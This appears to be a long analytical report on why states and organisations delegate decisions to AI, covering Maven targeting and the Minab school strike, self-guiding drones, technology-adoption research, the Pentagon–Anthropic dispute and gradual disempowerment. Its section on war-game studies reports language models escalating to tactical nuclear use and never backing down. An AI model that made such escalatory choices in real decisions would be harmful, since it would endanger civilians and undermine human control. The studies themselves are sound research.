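If a missile will arrive in three minutes and an air-defence crew needs four minutes to approve a shot, the crew may be killed before it can improve its procedure. Delay is less dangerous for a business such as a lender, which loses one borrower if it answers a day late but can still compete for the next.

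Jamming can also rule out human decisions, because an operator can steer a drone only while the radio link works. Suppose a drone hits its target eight times in ten with an operator, but only four times in ten when it has to pick out the target alone. If the enemy's jamming cuts one link in four, operators still do better, with six hits in ten. If it cuts three in four, they get only two hits in ten, and drones that need no link would do better.

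Restraint is also hard to enforce. Liability could persuade both lenders to keep their human checks only because a court can make them pay. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, but no court can reliably make a powerful state obey them.

### The security dilemma

Two states that only want to defend themselves can still push each other into delegating to AI. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A step one side takes to defend itself makes the other less safe, so the other responds, and both may end up worse off.

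Suppose two neighbouring countries each need 30 minutes to approve a missile strike. The first fears a surprise attack and buys an AI system that cuts its time to five minutes. The second realises that the first could also use the system to attack, destroying its launchers before its officers could approve a response, so it buys one too. Neither has gained an advantage, and each now has 25 fewer minutes to find out whether an alarm is false.

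Unlike the two lenders, who were after each other's customers, these states don't want anything from each other, so reassurance could help if each side believed it. But it is hard to believe, because a satellite can count missile launchers but can't show whether an officer still reviews each strike, and software that speeds up defence usually speeds up attack too.

US leaders describe military AI as a race. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for new commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release. It also sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and plans to use AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

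Some of the pressure comes from inside the Pentagon. Under the strategy, funding for AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions, and exercises that make little use of AI face a budget review. These rules give officers a reason to use more AI even if they doubt that a rival is ahead.

Safeguards have lagged behind the adoption of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that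 teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

### From finding a target to hitting it

An attack involves at least four steps. Somebody or something has to identify a possible target, recommend what to do about it, approve the strike and carry it out. Armed forces have delegated these steps to very different degrees:

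| Step | US strikes planned with Maven | Drones that attack without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Software labels objects in images and video, and analysts check the labels | Software on the drone |
| Recommendation | Software ranks targets and suggests which weapon to use | Software on the drone |
| Approval | Officers | Nobody after launch |
| Engagement | Crews launch the weapon | Software on the drone |

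Maven Smart System is the main US targeting platform, and the data company Palantir is its lead developer. It combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The software puts a yellow box around a possible target. The user can then compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

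*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Most of the work between finding a target and firing at it can therefore move to software while a person still gives the order. But an exercise can't show whether the smaller team would make more mistakes about who is inside a building.

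Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Keeping final decisions with humans gives officers formal authority. Whether they also have real authority depends on how well they can judge what the software shows them.

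Counts of "autonomous weapons" don't settle how much armed forces have delegated to AI, because nobody agrees on what the term means (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*).

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

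On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The newspaper's account of what went wrong relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven as a military facility, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

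People disagree about how much AI contributed. The officials describe a series of failures. They say the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, leaving one of ten at Central Command. Some of the command's staff also relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

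Former military officials told Semafor that humans caused the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, by feeding Maven stale data, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nothing published so far shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

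These explanations are compatible. The error began with an old record that people had failed to correct, and a person probably approved the strike. But if staff wrongly thought Maven was checking whether its intelligence was current, they had delegated a check that nobody was doing. Counting the strikes that a person approved would not reveal this. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added such a check and that it has already caught some anomalies.

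Minab does not show that AI makes these mistakes more common. As O'Connor points out, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 without any AI, killing 290 people. A fair comparison would need the share of strikes that hit the wrong target before and after Maven, and the Pentagon has not published those figures. Even if that share stayed the same, ten times as many strikes would mean ten times as many mistakes.

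As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, although officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. A UN fact-finding mission said in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

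### How much attention each target gets

One person who approved 1,000 strikes in a day without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people on duty around the clock would have more than 14 minutes for each, and 100 would have over two hours. Careful review at this pace therefore depends on having enough reviewers, and the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets.

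The reviewers probably also had more than a day, because planners chose many of these targets before the war began. Over the first month, the average was about 430 targets a day, which would give ten people on duty about 33 minutes of one person's time per target. But several people have to examine each target for different reasons, and they have other work to do. Army leaders also hope to go much faster, and Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which would leave a team of 20 with 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

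The military database listed the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a reviewer who relied on it would have missed the mistake even with an hour to check. Someone with a recent satellite image might have noticed the football pitch in seconds. Central Command's civilian-harm staff used to do this kind of checking. Ten of them, each working 12 hours, would have had about seven minutes for each of the 1,000 targets, compared with 43 seconds for one person. But none of them reviewed the site, partly because commanders had not involved them in the planning, and nobody knows whether they would have caught the mistake.

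An army can do some of this checking in peacetime, when it won't slow operations. Suppose 2% of the sites in a target database are no longer military. Comparing 150 randomly chosen entries with recent images would give a 95% chance of finding at least one outdated entry, which would signal that the database needs a full review. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

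### Drones without operators in Ukraine

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself.

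The wreckage is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it struck, but it can't show whether the software or a person chose the target. The software may have searched for something to attack, or it may have used the cameras only to find its way to a place that a person had chosen before launch. People would have kept much more control in the second case.

Ukraine may have gone as far. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer, said in June that ten drones had lost their communications link and then found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. His account is a clearer sign of full delegation than the wreckage, but it relies on a developer's word.

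Other Ukrainian developers are less enthusiastic. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. An army with a working radio link would therefore have good reason to keep its human operators. Jamming the link weakens that reason, and each side can decide how much jamming the other faces.

### Language models in war games

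*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested how language models make decisions in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive when there was one.

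In an earlier experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated to some degree and tended to start arms races.

These results are weak evidence about real wars. The researchers offered nuclear weapons as an option, nobody could die, and the models had no allies or voters to answer to. The 95% rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly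 change its choices. An officer who asked such a model how a cautious enemy would react could therefore get a misleading answer.

AI can also bring a war closer without recommending an attack. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had wrongly convinced the United States that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. People made every decision in the incident, but they relied on that intelligence, and the mistake came to light only after US forces had moved to force an inspection of the ship.

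### Why armies may change slowly

Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and AI may too. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that such a delay is typical of general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies before they have their full effect. They affect armed forces through many separate applications and by making the country's industry more productive. The largest effects come late because armed forces first have to change their equipment, organisation and skills.

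Their history of electricity also suggests that being first with one application matters less than having a strong civilian industry. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to electrify its forces as fully as Britain did. It did keep pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. If AI follows the same pattern, a state with good companies and engineers may lose little by taking an extra year to test its targeting software.

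Some US experience fits this view. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, nine years before the war on Iran. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI could help resupply ammunition and plan air missions. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

But an army that adopts AI slowly overall can still adopt it quickly for targeting. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, assuming growth continued at the rate Palantir claims. Leaders who believe they are in a race may also delegate to AI early, even if most of the benefits come late.

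Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. They answer for what their forces do, and a system that attacks the wrong ship could start a war their government doesn't want. Unlike most lenders, they also face an enemy trying to make the system fail. Camouflage and decoys can mislead an AI system, and a trick that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software. An army that delegates badly can therefore lose battles that a slower army would have won.

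Governments also want control over their suppliers. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a state cannot make full use of private experts while tightly controlling them. Rapid technical change pushes states to leave companies alone, while rivalry with other states pushes them to tighten control. The United States has alternated between several approaches, and its dispute with Anthropic over the uses of Claude is a recent example of this trade-off.

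The war on Iran also casts doubt on how much an army gains from speed. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly run out of listed targets, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven helped them hit far more targets, but they could not use it to find out whether doing so would end the war.

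## What happens to countries and organisations that refuse AI or cannot keep up?

Iran has survived nine months of war against a country with far better AI, but that is a short test. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, thinks that over centuries, societies that refuse a powerful technology either give in or lose out to those that use it.

### How competition pushes societies to adopt

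In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe accepts the old saying that technology opens a door, but adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology at first. Once one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others have to copy that group or gradually lose resources to it. This is the same selection process by which delegating firms could take over a lending market, but it acts on whole societies.

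Wars are rare, so people seldom see this process at work. Governments imagine losing a war and reform before one happens. Dafoe thinks this is why historians who study inventions up close find people making free choices, while those who compare centuries find trends that nobody chose.

Dafoe's clearest example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Matchlock guns remained in use, so Dafoe goes too far when he says that Japan lost the technology, but its weapons did fall far behind Europe's. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated their cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He told the Japanese that he would bring more ships the next year.

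After Japan opened up, about fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when reformers restored rule in the emperor's name. The new government sent people to the West to learn its industries, and by the Second World War Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

Japan's refusal lasted about two centuries, largely because the sea made the country hard to invade. It ended because of foreign pressure, not because the Japanese had tired of it. Adopting late did not ruin Japan, which caught up within a few decades. Dafoe chose this case because it is unusually clear. Elsewhere, people also copy technology from societies they admire, which makes it hard to tell how much they were driven by fear of those societies.

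### Refusals that lasted

Some societies have resisted adopting new technologies for a long time. *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, collects surprising premodern cases and argues that societies had more workable technological paths than we tend to assume. These societies mostly faced weaker competition from distant rivals than countries do now, so they are a limited guide to what happens to countries that refuse AI.

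In a modern example of refusal, Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 against switching on a nuclear power station they had already built, and the country still generates no nuclear power. Austria could do without it because it had other sources of power, could import electricity from neighbours with reactors, and did not need nuclear power to defend itself.

A country might keep AI out of its own offices but still buy goods that foreign firms design with it. That would work less well for anything the country has to do itself and quickly, such as air defence. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, which gives countries more room to refuse. But he adds that the fear of falling behind an adversary is still powerful in domestic politics.

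### Two centuries of technology adoption

If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when they have more rivals to fear. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) tested this with data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. It measured adoption as the yearly growth in the amount of each technology per person.

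To measure competition, they looked at how evenly states shared power. A state's share of power, π, is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. With *n* states,

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*)]

The measure of power concentration is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. In a world of four states, it would be 0.6 if one had 70% of the power and the others 10% each, but only 0.2 if one had 40% and the others 20% each. Milner and Solstad expected states to compete more when power is less concentrated, because more of them would then have a chance of winning a dispute.

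When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, the amount of a technology per person grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. After twenty years, a country would have about three times as much of that technology per person at the faster rate, compared with 2.3 times at the slower one. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are unlikely to help a country in a conflict, made the effect about a fifth larger.

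One explanation for why foreign threats push countries to adopt new technology is that the technology usually threatens people at home, who lobby the government to block it, and a threat from abroad makes blocking it more dangerous. Sweden's parliament, for example, had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and opponents argued that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to pay for railways. Swedes already knew that railways were useful in war, but defence had become more urgent. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building them.

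The statistics cannot prove that competition caused faster adoption. Milner and Solstad used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one variable help to predict another. Past concentration of power helped to predict adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. This pattern is consistent with competition driving adoption, but also with some other factor affecting power first and technology later. The measure of power also includes steel and energy use, which depend on technology, though the result held without them. Two centuries contain only a few big waves of adoption, so the evidence is weaker than the total of more than 80,000 observations suggests.

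The study shows that governments hurry when they feel threatened. They might do so even if the threat were exaggerated, so the study also leaves open what happens to countries that do not keep up.

### Three ways to become a target

If a country falls behind in AI, a stronger state could take what it wants from that country by force, or by threatening force as Perry did. The country could also become economically dependent on outsiders who control something it needs and can raise the price or withhold it. Outsiders could also break into its computer systems or disable them.

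Nobody has yet conquered a country because it lacked AI, and allies, geography and nuclear weapons still protect many states that are behind. The risk of cyberattack has changed much faster than the risk of conquest. Criminals can search the whole internet for anyone running faulty software, so they don't need an army or a quarrel with the victim.

AI has made those faults much easier to find. Organisations in an Anthropic pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws were serious or how many the organisations have fixed.

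The number of security flaws recorded worldwide passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but if that share stays the same as the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, to about 1,400.

Refusing AI does not protect countries and firms from attackers who use it, because they still run much of the same software as everyone else. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a security fix, and criminals need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets the criminals do it in one day, and the hospital still takes 30 days, it is exposed for 29.

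An emergency in October showed how many organisations a single software flaw can expose. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but identified no mass attack. The emergency does not show that organisations without AI suffered more.

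Installing fixes in a hurry can also break things. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). But the director of national intelligence blamed the security agency's outage on the rush to fix flaws.

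Countries without AI benefit from other people's discoveries, because anyone could install the PHP fixes for free, but they lack the means to check their own software and install thousands of fixes quickly. Some may be unable to buy that help. Anthropic lets US public-sector security teams use its Mythos 5.2 model only after vetting them, and a government that Anthropic or Washington distrusts might not get it at any price. Even with the model, people have to confirm each flaw and approve each fix, and Anthropic expects this checking to become the bottleneck.

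The hospital could avoid much of this work by renting its software from a large cloud company that installs the fixes. That would make it safer from criminals but more dependent on the company.

### Having no AI, or renting it

Suppose a ministry has 100 officials who decide 1,000 benefit claims a day. It rents an AI system from a foreign supplier, keeps 50 officials and decides 2,000 claims a day. If the supplier withdraws the system, the remaining officials can decide only 500 a day, half as many as the ministry decided before it had AI.

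Renting AI may still be the better choice, though it can make a country easier to coerce as well as richer. The ministry would decide more claims in the long run than if it had refused AI, unless the system was off more than two thirds of the time. But the supplier or its government could threaten to shut the system off just before an election, when losing 1,500 decisions a day would do the ministry the most harm.

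Milner and Solstad point out that a few dominant states can keep technology from others more easily than many competing ones can, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. The United States is now trying to do the same with AI chips. Chinese companies had got around limits on importing Nvidia's chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

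The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that estimate is right, the rule could slow Moonshot a great deal but would not stop it.

American companies depend on China too. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models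 from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

But these firms can download the models and run them on their own computers. China could not switch off a downloaded copy, though it could stop its companies from publishing better versions, and the model might contain faults or biases that its users have not found. A country's exposure therefore depends on how it gets its AI as well as on whether it has any:

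| How a country gets AI | What outsiders can do | What it keeps if they cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| It has none | Outproduce it and attack its software | Its existing staff and methods |
| It rents a foreign model | Raise the price, change the model or withdraw it | Whatever its staff can still do without AI |
| It downloads a foreign model | Withhold later versions | The model, as long as it has computers to run it |
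| It trains its own on imported chips | Stop selling it chips | Its models and the chips it already has |

A country that rents AI can protect itself by using several suppliers or by keeping a downloaded model in reserve. The reserve model might be a year behind the best, but a ministry that could still decide 1,700 claims a day with it would be much harder to threaten.

### Does it matter who is first?

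Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, rather than to whoever invents it first. If so, being a year behind would do less damage. The usual explanation is that great powers rise by dominating a few new industries and collecting large profits from them. Ding argues that the larger gains come decades later, as they did when armed forces adopted electricity.

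Ding compared the two explanations across three industrial revolutions. Japan provides the sharpest test because in the late twentieth century it dominated the production of key computer and communications technologies, while the United States spread computers more widely through its economy. Japan's productivity had been catching up with America's but stopped doing so in the 1990s.

Wide use of a technology requires many competent people, not just a few brilliant ones. Ding credits part of America's earlier rise to institutions that trained large numbers of average mechanical engineers. A country without a leading AI company could do the same by training accountants, nurses and engineers to use AI well.

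China's government has set targets for using AI as well as inventing it. In August 2025 its State Council called for more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting these targets would not guarantee large gains, since someone who owns a smart device may do nothing useful with it.

The countries with the best models are not always those that use AI most. Anthropic estimates that it is six to twelve months ahead of the big Chinese developers, according to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*. That is a company's assessment of its own rivals, but even a year's lead is short compared with the decades that Ding describes. The United States ranked only 24th in AI use in the second half of 2025, when 28% of its working-age people used generative AI, according to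 Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*. The share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. Neither country makes the advanced chips that AI runs on, so they may gain a lot from AI and still be easy to cut off from it.

The same report found that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones, and that the gap was growing. If Ding's theory is right, poorer countries should worry more about this gap than about their lack of a famous AI company.

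Ding's argument is based on three revolutions, which is a small sample. It concerns economic power over decades, so it does not apply to a hospital that has days to install a fix. It could also fail for AI if the leaders' models helped them build better ones so fast that followers never caught up.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The leading AI companies are based in the US, yet even the US government has struggled over the terms on which it uses AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the government's dispute with Anthropic began.

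US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under rules that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

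On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that he was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies that relied on them had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

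Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the military's need for AI during a war. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government and that the other designation was arbitrary.

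On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the designation it was considering. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that they did not matter. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

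The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. In October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

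### Who had power over whom?

Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon's daily use of Claude than the dispute suggests. The California court found it undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Its two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic did control the training of the next model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington judges relied on this, since a customer that wants newer models has to trust whoever trains them.

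The Pentagon could replace its supplier, but not quickly. Its deadline passed in late August, but it didn't say it had stopped using Anthropic's products until 5 October. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said the military had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. Claude was deeply embedded in the Maven targeting system. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

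Palantir, which runs Maven, says the change did not disrupt operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but both accounts could be true, because a customer can switch suppliers without disruption if it has seven months and the old system keeps working in the meantime.

Anthropic's refusal hurt it and helped its rivals. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and some military departments now use OpenAI's tools more widely. Suppliers face competitive pressure because a company that insists on a safeguard can lose the customer to one that does not. Seventeen former national security officials warned the Washington court that companies would have less reason to set safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National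 Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon got the freedom it wanted. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to tell whether the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

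The government still wanted Anthropic's best technology. Weeks after calling the company a threat, officials were discussing how to use Mythos to protect important software. Qualified public-sector security teams can now use it.

A foreign government that rented Claude would be in a much weaker position in a dispute like this. The Pentagon had three other American suppliers, a legal threat that could force Anthropic to keep serving it, and a copy of the model that the company could not switch off. A small country that used the model over the internet would have none of these protections if Anthropic withdrew it, or if Washington ordered the company to.

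## If people's work is needed less, do they lose their hold on the state?

A small country that rents its AI is vulnerable because it needs the supplier more than the supplier needs it. Citizens could end up in the same position with their own government if AI did most of the work the government now needs from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system seizes power.

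### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments do what people want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. A company needs staff, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so even a dictator who lets people go hungry and unschooled will soon have a weaker economy and army. This dependence is easy to overlook because there has never been a large society without it.

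If AI does the work, the need for people's work disappears. Votes and purchases also weaken, because much of their force came from that need. A strike achieves little if the company can run without the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the customers have hardly any money. People can still vote, but a government that ignores the result has less to fear from them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, citizens would keep their formal authority over the government but lose their real authority.

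Two further premises explain why the damage might spread. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. Power in one part of society also brings power in another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and a company that had replaced its workers could use its profits to lobby against rules that would help those workers. If the economy, the government and culture all drift away from what people want, none can correct the others.

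All of this could happen without anyone planning it, since each company and ministry could adopt AI for ordinary reasons. The most doubtful premise is that votes lose their power once governments no longer need voters' work. Oil-dependent countries, armies that have shrunk and retired people all provide evidence on this, but none fully tests it.

### Taxes, and how much people still earn

Governments get much of their money from taxes on work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise this way, as a share of national income:

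maximum = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the labour share, the part paid to people for their work. The elasticity ε measures how much taxed work shrinks as the tax on it rises. If ε is 1, the most a government can raise from wages is 37.5% of national income when the labour share is 60%, 17% when it is 20%, and less than 5% when it is 5%. The government would then have to tax something else, such as spending or the profits of AI companies.

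*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that this would change what governments pay for. Today a government that builds a school gets some of the money back when the pupils grow up and pay tax. If AI did their jobs, the government would get nothing back. Parents might still want a human teacher, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for one. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rich country that came to rely on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil would have much less financial interest in its people.

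No large country is close to that yet. Kulveit and colleagues say the US labour share has been around 60% for over a century. A narrower official measure, covering nonfarm businesses, fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in the early 2010s, and was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI cannot have caused it.

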